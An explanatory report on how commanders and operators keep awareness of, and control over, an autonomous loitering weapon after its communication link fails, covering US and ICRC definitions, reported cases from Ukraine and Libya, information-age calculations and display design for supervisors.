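# Human awareness, intervention and assurance when an autonomous weapon is out of communication

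## Weapons that operate without a live link to their operators

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. So far, most such weapons have had someone monitoring them, over a radio link or from a nearby console, who could stop them. But some weapons keep searching for targets after their link fails, and others never had a link. In both cases, the commanders and operators who launched the weapon, and who are responsible for what it destroys, cannot receive its sensor data or send it orders.

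### Who picks the target

States have negotiated in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is, and much of the public argument uses definitions from the US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects it after activation, with no further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, although it may track the target, time the shot and steer itself to impact. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that needs no permission to attack, but an operator can step in and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

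The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on how broad a "specific target group" can be. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. A drone that an operator sends against a column on the screen is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same drone is autonomous if the operator sends it after any tank of that model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. With a working link, an operator could look at the new scene and choose again. Without one, a semi-autonomous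 attack becomes more like an autonomous one, even though nobody has decided that it should.

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), an autonomous weapon attacks when something in its surroundings matches a general target profile, so the user does not know the specific target, or exactly when and where the attack will happen. Such a weapon need not be sophisticated, and those in service in 2019 generally ran on simple rules.

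Many people talk of a human "in the loop", who chooses or approves each target, or "on the loop", who supervises and can veto. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop these phrases because they imply continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. His Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, and he points out that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not a human in the loop. An officer can exercise that judgment before launch. In June 2026 a Pentagon official still told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

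Whether a weapon is autonomous does not depend on whether it has a link to its operator. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has deployed on its ships since 1980, engages incoming missiles on its own once an operator switches it to automatic, even though the operator is aboard the ship. A homing missile that nobody can recall is semi-autonomous, provided a person chose its target. When an operator-supervised weapon loses its link, it loses that supervision, but its level of autonomy stays the same.

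The American wording may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. No revised text has appeared publicly. CSIS wants the definition to cover targeting software as well as the drone or missile it commands.

### Four ways to lose touch

A weapon is out of communication when it and its operators cannot exchange messages, whatever the cause. Several quite different situations can put a weapon in this state or close to it.

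A degraded link still carries some messages, but late, with gaps, or in only one direction. Control becomes less direct as the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response grows. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, gives a range of milliseconds to minutes for this delay.

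When a weapon loses its link, its operators can neither receive data from it nor send it commands. They did not choose when the link was lost, and they do not know whether or when contact will return.

A commander may order the crew to keep a working link off because radio transmissions can reveal where the weapon and its controllers are. In that case, the commander knows beforehand when contact will end.

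Finally, some weapons have no link because the designers never fitted one.

A weapon built without a radio may operate in the same way as one that has lost its link, but the two differ for the people who use them. An officer who releases a weapon with no radio has had to consider beforehand whether the attack is acceptable with no way of stopping it, while an officer who expected live video for the whole mission may never have considered this.

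CSIS lists electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth as reasons that links fail. Jamming, the most common form of electronic warfare against drones, drowns out the signal with radio noise. Hills and buildings block radio waves. Distance weakens them, and beyond the horizon the Earth blocks the path between the two antennas. A satellite or relay aircraft can bridge the gap, but it adds another component that can fail. Sea water absorbs most radio signals within a short distance, so a submerged vehicle has to come up to use radio or else communicate by sound, which is slow and carries little data. The Department of Defense counts communications degradation and jamming among the causes of weapon "failure", along with coding errors and human error. It requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended to break off or get further operator input.

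One military argument for weapons that can operate without a link is that remotely piloted drones usually fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose theirs, according to CSIS. In Ukraine, drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, so a large part of each force's firepower depends on a radio signal. Remote piloting also requires more people. By CSIS's count, it takes three to six to hit a target with a single first-person-view drone. Horowitz points to a possible war in the Indo-Pacific, where US forces may have to fight without reliable communications.

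Speed is another reason to automate weapons, even where the radio works. The Phalanx has an automatic mode because missiles can arrive in greater numbers than a person can track. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now accepts that the pace of future war may require completely autonomous systems, according to the Bloomberg report. In the same report, the Pentagon said that its current AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

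CSIS and Horowitz both want the United States to move faster on autonomy, so they may overstate how badly it needs such weapons. Their point that communication links are fragile does not depend on those estimates, since both armies in Ukraine face jamming every day.

### What is on record, and what is only alleged

The naval mine is the oldest example. It waits in the water until a passing ship sets off its sensor, and with an ordinary mine no person decides whether to attack that particular ship. Whether mines count as autonomous weapons is disputed. They do not search for targets, and the Department of Defense excludes them from its directive. Navies compensate for the missing link by controlling the area around the mine. Boulanin and colleagues describe exclusion zones for civilian shipping, with warnings, as a kind of control that already restricts the use of sea mines.

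The Harpy comes closer to what most people mean by an autonomous weapon. It is an Israeli loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. According to the ICRC, loitering weapons of this sort find a radar by comparing the radio signals they pick up with a signature that people programmed in beforehand. This is solid evidence of what the weapon can do, but it does not describe any particular attack or who was in contact with the weapon at the time.

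The evidence from Ukraine is more recent but much less clear. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine there. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone strikes of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could also adjust their flight path after losing the signal and use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. If so, they were semi-autonomous weapons that could complete an attack out of communication, though this does not show how many had to.

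Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets by itself where jamming has cut off radio control. The claim comes from one side in the war, and outside analysis does not settle it. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper, it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, which seems to contradict the earlier statement.

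A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous because it could attack without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, rejects that conclusion and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

Arguments like these often remain unresolved because knowing what a weapon can do does not establish how its owners used it. The Altius drone, made by the American firm Anduril, can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision on each target. Wreckage might show what software a drone carried, but not necessarily which mode the crew had chosen.

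Older surveys may be out of date. In 2019 the ICRC cited a SIPRI count of 49 weapons that met its definition of autonomous, and reported that a human supervised almost all of them in real time. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues wrote that humans directly supervised every existing autonomous weapon. If even part of the reporting on the V2U is accurate, that is no longer true.

### Before, during and after

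People can exercise control over a weapon before they launch it, during its mission, and afterward. Losing communication with the weapon affects their control much more at some of these stages than at others.

| Moment | What people can do | What silence does |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the weapon, train its crew, set the target type, area and duration, decide whether to launch | Leaves those decisions in force, but nobody can revise them |
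| During the mission | Watch, veto an attack, change the task, deactivate the weapon | Removes all of these |
| After the mission | Assess the damage, investigate, change the weapon or the rules for its use | Leaves this possible, with fewer records to work from |

According to the ICRC, a supervisor who wants to intervene needs an understanding of the situation, enough time to act, and a mechanism for acting, which means a communication link or physical controls. Nobody can reach physical controls on a weapon in flight, so once the link is lost the supervisor cannot call the weapon off, even with a perfect view from another aircraft and an hour to decide.

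People can still act on the surroundings of a weapon they can't communicate with. For example, a patrol boat can turn a fishing vessel away from a minefield without any link to the mines. This works best at sea or on unpopulated land, and Boulanin and colleagues doubt that it would be enough in populated areas.

Horowitz thinks careful judgment before launch can be enough. He imagines a missile with AI targeting in an air battle where no communication is possible. A commander has authorised force, an operator launches the missile, and after that nobody can overrule it. He says the same is true of today's radar-guided missiles, and the only difference is the new missile's smarter seeker. The ICRC's 2019 position rules this out. The ICRC called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements", and a weapon out of communication has none of them. The joint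 study of 2020 accepts that in some narrow circumstances limits on the weapon and control of its surroundings might give enough certainty without live supervision, but only for weapons that attack objects, not people.

Horowitz's comparison works well for a missile on a short flight towards aircraft that its crew already know about, but it weakens as the search gets longer and wider. Boulanin and colleagues note that the outcome becomes less predictable because the scene changes with time and a larger area holds more surprises. Horowitz also considers a harder case, a future uncrewed aircraft with authority to hunt enemy bombers, and there too he would rely on the commander who approved the mission. How far his argument extends from a brief missile flight to a patrol depends on what can go wrong between the commander's approval and the attack.

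### A weapon that goes silent at minute 12

From here on, this report uses a hypothetical example. A commander approves a loitering munition to attack military radars inside a 10 km by 10 km square for 60 minutes from launch. An operator monitors the munition over a data link and can call off an attack. At minute 12, the link fails. At minute 42, the weapon detects a signal inside the square that matches its target profile.

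Under the American definitions this weapon is autonomous from the start, because "military radars in this square" is a class of target and no operator has chosen a specific radar. For the first 12 minutes it is also operator-supervised. For the next 30 minutes it searches up to 100 square kilometres while nobody can see its sensor data or stop it. When it finds the signal, the approval is valid for another 18 minutes. Only the link has failed, and the target is within every limit the commander set. But the commander set those limits before launch, expecting an operator to catch any changes.

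## What a person can still know after the last message

When the link to the loitering munition fails at minute 12, the operator still remembers the last pictures, knows the weapon's orders and can estimate its remaining fuel. But all of this is memory or calculation, and most of it gets less reliable the longer the link is down.

### Perception, comprehension and projection

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divided situational awareness into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant things in the surroundings, comprehension is understanding how they affect the person's goals, and projection is predicting what they will do next. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, applies these levels to a tactical commander. The commander perceives the location and type of enemy forces, comprehends how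 the arrival of enemy aircraft affects the plan, and projects where those aircraft will attack.

Each level depends on the one below it, so a break in perception affects all three. After minute 12 the operator perceives nothing more through the weapon. Comprehension continues but becomes outdated. The judgment that "the road is empty because the village has been evacuated" may have been correct at minute 12 and wrong by minute 30. People with a working link use projection to think about the future, but an operator who has lost the link needs it even to say what is happening now.

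Endsley also listed the typical errors at each level, and *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* applies the list to 200 incident reports from medicine. Three of these errors are especially relevant to a silent weapon. At the first level, the data are not available. At the second, people rely too much on default values, filling gaps with whatever is normally the case. At the third, they project current trends too far. Defaults are particularly dangerous here because people tend to keep them until something contradicts them, and a silent weapon cannot send contradicting information.

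A working link does not guarantee good awareness either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Puscas, a badly designed display led the controllers to think the aircraft was descending towards the ship when it was not. Puscas also points out that people who only supervise a machine cannot stay attentive for long. The last message therefore shows only the most that an operator could have known. If it arrives at minute 12 but the operator last looked properly at the screen at minute 9, the operator's information is already three minutes old when the silence starts.

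Endsley's model is the most popular in its field, but it has critics. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, argue that awareness is spread across people and devices, each holding part of what the whole system needs, rather than existing only in one person's head. They also doubt that people constantly check their actions against fresh input. Experienced drivers, for example, can get by on very little of it, and their expectations sometimes override what is in front of them. Endsley had already answered earlier critics in 2015, arguing in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that they had misunderstood her model. The two views differ little when applied to a weapon out of communication. If skilled people can act smoothly on expectation alone, an experienced operator may feel well informed long after the information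 has run out.

### The weapon, the target area and the wider situation

Losing contact with the weapon affects different parts of the operator's knowledge in different ways. The operator needs to know about the weapon itself, the area it is searching, and the wider situation, such as new orders, a ceasefire or the movements of friendly troops.

Losing contact reduces the operator's knowledge of the weapon most, because nearly all of it came from the weapon itself. A friendly radar might still detect the munition in the air, and somebody might hear an explosion, but neither would show how much fuel is left or whether a sensor has failed. The operator cannot tell whether the weapon has been jammed or has crashed, because no messages arrive in either case.

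Puscas describes three properties that people need to control an autonomous system: observability (they can monitor its status), predictability (they understand how it behaves) and directability (they can influence it). When communication is lost, the operator loses observability and directability, but keeps predictability to the extent that they learned before launch how the weapon works.

The ICRC distinguishes two senses of predictability. In the narrow sense, people can predict the process by which a system works. In the broad sense, they can predict the results of using it. A landmine is almost perfectly predictable in the narrow sense, since it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, but nobody knows who will set it off or when. The user of an anti-radar loitering munition may likewise be certain that it will attack only one type of signal, but not know whether there are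 civilians beside the transmitter. So an operator who has lost contact with a weapon can be right about what it is doing and still not know what effects its attack will have.

People who supervise machines in space or deep under the sea have a similar problem, because delays rule out direct control. The ICRC notes that they depend on knowing how the machine will behave, which requires a predictable environment. People who supervise autonomous weapons can rely on this less, because war is usually less predictable than the seabed.

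After the munition's link fails, the operator may still be able to watch the target area through a second drone, a satellite or soldiers on a hill. Each source has its own delay, though, and whatever cut off the munition may also cut off the second drone.

A commander can still learn about the wider situation after losing the link to the munition. If headquarters learns of a ceasefire at minute 25, the commander can know about it at minute 26, but the weapon cannot receive the news and continues with the orders it had at minute 12. A submarine crew under radio silence is worse off because it loses contact with headquarters and its weapons at the same time.

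### How old is the newest report?

Network engineers have a simple measure for this problem, which they call age of information. It is the time since someone's newest report was generated, not the time since it arrived. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, write it as

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where t is the time now and u(t) is the time stamp on the freshest report received so far. *Balancing Timeliness and Privacy in Discrete-Time Updating Systems* (2025) uses the same definition, with time divided into slots.

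The age of the latest report rises by one minute every minute until a new report arrives. It then drops, but not to zero, because the new report took time to travel. Plotted over time, the age forms a sawtooth. In the running example, no further report arrives, so the age keeps rising. If the final report arrived at minute 12 with no delay, its age at minute 42 is 42 − 12 = 30 minutes. If it spent two minutes in a congested link before arriving at minute 12, it describes minute 10 and is 32 minutes old at minute 42.

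Sending more data over a weak link can worsen congestion, although an operator who is losing track of events will want the weapon to do so. Yates and colleagues explain that sending updates as fast as possible can create a queue, so that every update is stale by the time it arrives. In the simplest queue they analyse, information is freshest when the channel is busy only about 53 percent of the time. A video feed can therefore look continuous while falling further behind, and the operator may not notice unless the display shows when each image was taken.

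Averages can hide a long silence. If the munition reported continuously for 12 minutes and then stopped, the average age of the operator's picture over the first 42 minutes would be about 10.7 minutes, even though the newest report would be 30 minutes old by the end of that period. A threshold is more useful to a commander. If the commander considers any picture older than five minutes too old to rely on, the operator's picture is too old from minute 17 until the mission ends at minute 60, about 72 percent of the mission.

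Age also says nothing about how wrong a report has become. A 30-minute-old report of a bridge is probably still correct, but a report of the same age about a moving convoy may be worthless. Yates and colleagues give a formula for the estimation error in systems where random disturbances add up over time. For a single quantity it comes down to

E(Δ) = σ² × (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(Δ−1)))

Here E is the expected squared error, and σ² is the variance of the random disturbance in each time step, for instance each minute. The factor a determines how much of a deviation carries over into the next step.

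If a is 0.9, deviations fade, and after 30 minutes of silence the squared error is about 5.3σ² and has almost stopped growing. A guard vehicle that always returns to its base behaves roughly like this. After a while the operator does not know exactly where it is, but it will not be far away. If a is 1, deviations persist, and the squared error after the same 30 minutes is 30σ². If a is 1.1, deviations grow, as they might when a skirmish draws in more troops, and the squared error is about 1,445σ².

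### Thirty minutes of silence in numbers

If the last picture showed a vehicle that can travel at 40 km/h, then 30 minutes later, at minute 42, it could be anywhere within 20 km of where it was seen. That circle has an area of π × 20², or about 1,257 square kilometres, more than 12 times the area the munition is searching. The circle's area grows with the square of the time since the picture, and it exceeds the area of the search square after only about eight and a half minutes.

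To be certain at minute 12 that no such vehicle can be inside the square at minute 42, the operator would have to see that there are none in the square or within 20 km of it. That whole area is about 2,157 square kilometres.

The circle shows where the vehicle could be, without indicating which locations are most likely. It assumes that the driver sets off immediately across open ground, in a straight line and at full speed. Real drivers follow roads, and many vehicles stay parked, so the circle usually overstates the operator's uncertainty. It can also be too small, because the same vehicle might reach 80 km/h on a good road, which would make the area four times as large.

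Another calculation concerns people who were not in the picture at all. Suppose the operator saw no civilians in the target zone at minute 12, and that civilians enter it at random 0.5 times an hour on average. Over half an hour the expected number of entries is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If entries are independent of each other and equally likely at any moment, they follow what statisticians call a Poisson process, and the chance of no entry is e^(−0.25), or about 78 percent. The chance of at least one is

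1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22 percent.

The 22 percent figure is the chance that a civilian has entered the zone, even if they have since left. If visits last ten minutes on average, with some much shorter and some much longer, the chance that a civilian is in the zone at minute 42 is about 8 percent. If the people who arrive stay, it is close to 22 percent.

The result depends heavily on the rate, and in a war nobody is likely to know the rate well.

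| Assumption about civilian entries | Chance of at least one in 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 an hour, constant | 5% |
| 0.5 an hour, constant | 22% |
| 2 an hour, constant | 63% |
| 12 a day, all between 7 and 9 in the morning; silence falls within those hours | 95% |
| 12 a day, all between 7 and 9 in the morning; silence falls outside those hours | 0% |

The last two rows have the same daily average as the second, 0.5 an hour. If the zone contains a road that people take to a market, the 22 percent figure is far too low in the morning and too high the rest of the day.

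Daily patterns also mean that newer information is not always better. Yates and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a report never becomes more informative about the present as it gets older. One condition is that the process is a stationary Markov chain, which means that only its current state affects what comes next and that the odds do not change with the time of day. Civilian life does not meet this condition because it follows daily patterns. At eight in the morning, a picture of the road taken at eight o'clock yesterday may be a better guide than one taken at midnight.

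Another condition is that the timing of the reports is unrelated to events. Jamming can violate this condition. If an enemy starts jamming because its convoy is about to move, the link fails just before the last picture becomes wrong. The operator should then treat the silence as a sign that something may have changed, and the real error will be larger than a calculation based only on the picture's age suggests.

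The Poisson calculation has a similar weakness, because it assumes civilians arrive independently. Families fleeing the same shelling arrive together, and civilians are most likely to travel when there is fighting nearby.

None of these figures comes from a real operation, but real strikes have gone wrong in this way over much shorter gaps. U.S. Central Command (2016) concluded that 24 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria over the previous year may have killed 64 civilians and injured 8. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CENTCOM Releases Civilian Casualty Figures* reports that in several of them, civilians entered the target area after the aircraft released its weapons. Iraq Business News' *US Airstrikes May Have Killed 64 Civilians* reproduces the list, which includes a strike near Dayr az Zawr in November 2015 that killed five people who had arrived after weapon release. Air & Space Forces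 Magazine also reported an earlier case in which an aircraft fired at a combatant on a motorcycle stopped at an intersection, and another vehicle pulled up before the weapon hit.

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because the command listed only strikes that it believed had harmed civilians. They show that a picture of the target area can become fatally outdated while a weapon falls. The fall normally takes a minute or two at most, whereas the munition in the example has been out of contact for 30 minutes.

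### Whether the weapon's own sensors make up for it

One could argue, with some justification, that the operator's ignorance matters little because the munition is on the spot and its sensors still work. A missile aimed at coordinates from minute 12 would hit where the radar used to be, while the loitering munition attacks the signal where it is at minute 42. If the only question is whether a matching radar is transmitting inside the square now, the weapon has better data than the operator.

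But a commander also needs answers to other questions. At minute 42, assuming headquarters can still reach the commander and no other sensor is watching the square, the newest data are as follows.

| Subject | What the commander has | What the weapon has |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's position, fuel and condition | 30 minutes old | Current, if its sensors work |
| The target area | 30 minutes old | Current, but only for what its sensors can detect |
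| Orders, ceasefires, friendly positions | Current | At least 30 minutes old |

The weapon's advantage in the second row is limited by what its sensor can detect. A receiver that picks up radar signals does not detect people, so it provides no data about a bus parked beside the radar. A weapon with a camera and image-recognition software could do better. The ICRC objected in 2019 that such software does not understand meaning or context and makes mistakes a person never would. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the objection about mistakes may now be weaker.

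Better recognition would not solve the problem of context, however. Suppose friendly troops capture the radar at minute 30 and keep it running. It still emits the same signal and looks the same from the air. The commander receives a message about the capture but cannot pass the news to the munition. A ceasefire would not show up in the sensor data either. In both cases, even a perfect sensor would still match the radar to the target profile, although the radar would no longer be a legitimate target.

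Stanton and colleagues take a distributed view of awareness, in which a system's knowledge includes both what its people know and what its devices have captured. On this view, the system in the example has all the information it needs, since the munition has the radar's current location and the commander knows that the radar has changed hands. The problem is that nobody can put the two facts together. Stanton and colleagues discuss the loss of Air France flight 447, in which the cockpit systems no longer had the current airspeed and the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not know why. Those pilots were sitting in front of their instruments, whereas the commander in the example cannot see the munition's instruments at all.

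How far the weapon's sensors can stand in for a person therefore depends on what could make the attack wrong. A seeker can measure where a warship has gone on an empty sea, but it usually cannot detect a surrender, a captured position or a family sheltering in the next building. It is a legal question whether a commander who did not know about such a change is to blame. But fresh data from the weapon's sensors would not have prevented the mistake, and in the case of the captured radar, the data would only help the weapon hit friendly troops.

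## The information accountable people need before, during and after silence

An operator who has lost contact with a weapon gets no more information from it, so people have to gather most of the information they will need before the silence begins. What they need to know depends on the decisions they face, which change over the course of a mission.

| Stage | Decision | Information it requires |
|---|---|---|
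| Before launch | Whether to launch, and within what limits | The weapon's limits, the conditions in which testers have tried it, its fallback behaviour, and when to expect contact |
| At link loss | Whether the silence is routine or hostile, and whether to hold other launches | The last confirmed state, and signs of a fault or an attack |
| During silence | Whom to warn or keep away, and where to send another sensor | Everywhere the weapon could now be, and everything it could have done |
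| At reconnection | Whether the mission may continue, where to send help, what to change | What the weapon attacked, what it passed over, and which limits it reached |

Fallback behaviour is whatever the designers or crew have set the weapon to do once it judges the link lost.

### Before launch

Puscas says operators need a good mental model of an autonomous weapon before they use it. They should know how much it does by itself, what range of behaviour to expect and, if its software learns, how that behaviour may change over time. She also cites the 2012 version of the Pentagon directive, which required an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with traceable feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Once contact is lost, the interface no longer helps, and operators have only their mental model to rely on.

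A readback takes little effort and can catch mistakes. Puscas describes an exchange in which the operator enters coordinates and the system replies with its own coordinates and an estimate of collateral damage. The munition in the example could likewise return the corners of the square, the end time and the target type as its software has stored them. This may be the last chance to correct an error such as typing 600 minutes instead of 60.

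The commander should also see how current conditions differ from the weapon's test conditions. A limit of 100 square kilometres gives little assurance if the munition has flown only over dry, flat land and the area covers a rainy coast.

Knowing when to expect contact makes silence easier to interpret. If a munition is due to report at minute 20 and doesn't, the operator knows then that something has gone wrong. Robotics researchers already schedule contact in this way. In *FlyKites* (2025), each robot exploring beyond radio range follows a list of communication events, each with a partner, a meeting place and a time window. *iHERO* (2024) sets a maximum delay before the operator must receive an update, 150 seconds in one case with five robots.

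That maximum delay limits how far the robots can explore, because they have to come back into range. If the munition flies at 120 km/h and must report every ten minutes, it can fly at most five minutes, or 10 km, beyond radio range before turning back. Halving the interval would halve that distance, so a commander who wants more recent information has to accept a smaller search area or put a relay closer to it.

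### When the link drops

The operator first needs the weapon's last confirmed state: its position, heading, fuel and faults, whether it had begun an attack, and when it recorded this information. A display that keeps moving the weapon's icon along its planned route after minute 12 would mix this record with guesswork.

With many weapons in the air, the operator might not notice that one has gone silent. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), people watched seven-second clips of a drone swarm and reported the colour of the drone that vanished. The researchers chose this task to measure how many drones a person can track, and they point out that software could often flag a real failure automatically.

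The operator also has to judge whether the cause looks like a fault or an attack. A faulty radio affects one weapon, but jamming may also cut off the next one the crew launches. The place where the link was lost is one clue. *MoRoCo* (2025), a system for coordinating several operators and robots, includes measurements of signal strength at different robot positions in an office. With a similar map of the battlefield, an operator would be less surprised to lose the link behind a hill than in a place where the signal is normally strong.

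Other drones provide another clue. Suppose that 60 percent of link losses in the area come from faults and 40 percent from jamming. Suppose also that jamming cuts off a second drone nearby 80 percent of the time, while a fault in the munition coincides with a second loss only 5 percent of the time. If both links fail together, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of jamming as

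(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 91 percent.

If the second drone stays in contact, the chance is about 12 percent. These inputs are invented, and a real crew could only estimate them roughly. Still, the state of the second link changes the chance so much that it should be on the same screen as the warning about the first link.

### While the weapon is silent

Suppose the munition was in the middle of the square at minute 12. At 120 km/h, it covers 2 km a minute, so at minute 13 it could be anywhere within 2 km of its last position. After about three and a half minutes, it could have reached any corner. The area it could be in then stops growing, because the munition's limits keep it inside the square. From then on, the display should shade all 100 square kilometres, because a fixed icon at the last position would make the munition's location look more certain than it is.

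This assumes that the limits work. If the navigation has failed, the weapon could have flown 60 km in any direction by minute 42, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. The display should therefore show two outlines, one for a weapon working as intended and one for a weapon that isn't. Friendly troops can stay out of the smaller area. Nobody can clear the larger one, but air traffic controllers inside it may need a warning.

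If the weapon follows a fixed search pattern, the operator can narrow down the region. *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (Rahmati, Arjula and Pompili, 2019) predicts an underwater vehicle's position with a Kalman filter, a standard way to combine a model of motion with sensor readings. Between readings, the prediction error grows according to Yates and colleagues' formula for estimation error. If wind randomly pushes the munition off course by a typical 100 m a minute and nothing corrects the drift (a = 1 in the formula), the typical error after 30 minutes is 100 × √30, or about 550 m. The operator could then shade a patch roughly a kilometre across that moves along the planned route. But the mission's purpose is to follow a signal, and the prediction fails as soon as the munition leaves its route to do so.

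The operator also needs to know what the weapon may have done. At minute 42 it may still be searching, or it may have attacked, crashed or begun its fallback behaviour. The display could list these possibilities and drop each one when the evidence rules it out. For example, it could drop "still searching" once the fuel must have run out.

*Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026), a paper on headsets that overlay graphics on a user's view of a robot, argues that abstract confidence values help less than knowing where to pay attention or make a correction. It suggests marking areas where tracking is poor and showing when a planned movement needs renewed approval. For the silent munition, "could have reached the market road since minute 14" would be more useful than "position confidence 20 percent" because someone can act on it.

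### When contact returns

If the link comes back at minute 35, the operator may have only seconds to decide whether to continue the mission. The display should first show whether the weapon has attacked anything or is about to, and then which limits it has reached. A munition that has turned back at the same boundary three times may have a navigation error, or there may be a strong signal just outside the square.

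Information about the possible targets the munition rejected is less urgent, but it shows how the target profile works in practice. If the munition only narrowly rejected a civilian weather radar, the profile may be too loose for the next mission, even though nothing went wrong on this one.

A backlog of messages can hide an important one. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a display for robots that search tunnels and report the objects they find. The display merges reports of the same type within 3 m of each other and flashes new reports in large white text. Highlighting new reports would also suit a display for weapons, but merging them would be risky because two attacks on the same spot could appear as one. The tunnel display avoids part of this problem by letting the supervisor select the individual reports as well as the merged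 one.

A loitering munition that hits its target is destroyed in the attack, so it never reconnects. Anything it recorded after minute 12 is lost unless it transmitted the data before impact. If nothing has arrived by minute 60, the operator needs another source, such as a second drone, to tell an attack from a crash. Mission records are therefore much more useful for aircraft and underwater vehicles that return. A good record would contain the sensor data behind each attack, the limits in force and the operating mode, all timestamped. The mode is especially important because wreckage may not reveal it.

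### A model of what a machine should report

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sorts the information that an operator needs from an intelligent machine into three levels, adapted from Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. These levels offer one way to decide which facts a weapon should send while it can still communicate.

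Level 1 is the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the machine takes into account. Level 3 is what the machine projects will happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are. For the munition, a level 1 report might be "searching the north-east quarter". Level 2 would add "because the other three quarters are finished", and level 3 would add "search complete at about minute 50, rain may reduce sensor range".

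Endsley's levels of situation awareness build on one another, but an operator can do without some of the levels of information a machine could provide. According to Chen and colleagues, the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough when time is short. They also do not expect more transparency always to produce more trust, since an operator should trust a system less if the interface reveals that it is unreliable.

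The model assumes that the machine can report, so it doesn't cover silence directly, but it can still guide what to send before an expected loss of contact. A munition's position is out of date within a minute, while its search plan and the rules for changing that plan may hold for an hour. A munition about to fly behind a mountain should therefore send its plan as well as its position.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model to two-way communication, so that the machine also receives the person's goals and reasoning. A weapon out of communication cannot receive either, as the captured radar example shows.

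### Experiments with the model

The best-known test is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016). College students directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicles in a simulation. For each mission, a software planner recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each student completed eight missions with basic plan information, eight with the planner's reasoning added, and eight with its projections and uncertainty added as well. In three of every eight missions, the planner's first choice was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, so a student who always accepted it would have been right only 62.5 percent of the time.

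Students performed best with the most information. They were better at accepting good recommendations and at rejecting bad ones. They also trusted the planner more, with no increase in workload or response time.

The 2018 paper also reports a replication by Stowers and colleagues that tested uncertainty separately from the other projections. People again performed best when the screen showed everything, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took longer to respond. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a conference paper, tested an interface based on the same model. People performed better when the interface showed uncertainty but seemed to consider it less usable, so operators' preferences are a poor guide to what helps them.

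An experiment with a simulated robotic mule carrying supplies for an infantry squad had a less consistent result. People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when its display included projections, and their workload did not change. Also displaying uncertainty gave no further benefit. Uncertainty may have mattered little in that task, but it is most of what an operator needs to know about a weapon that has been silent for half an hour.

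An experiment by Wright and colleagues complicates the design of displays for periods of silence. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a software assistant called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw the reason with the time of the report, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". When participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason alone made them less complacent and better at choosing, but adding the time removed the improvement.

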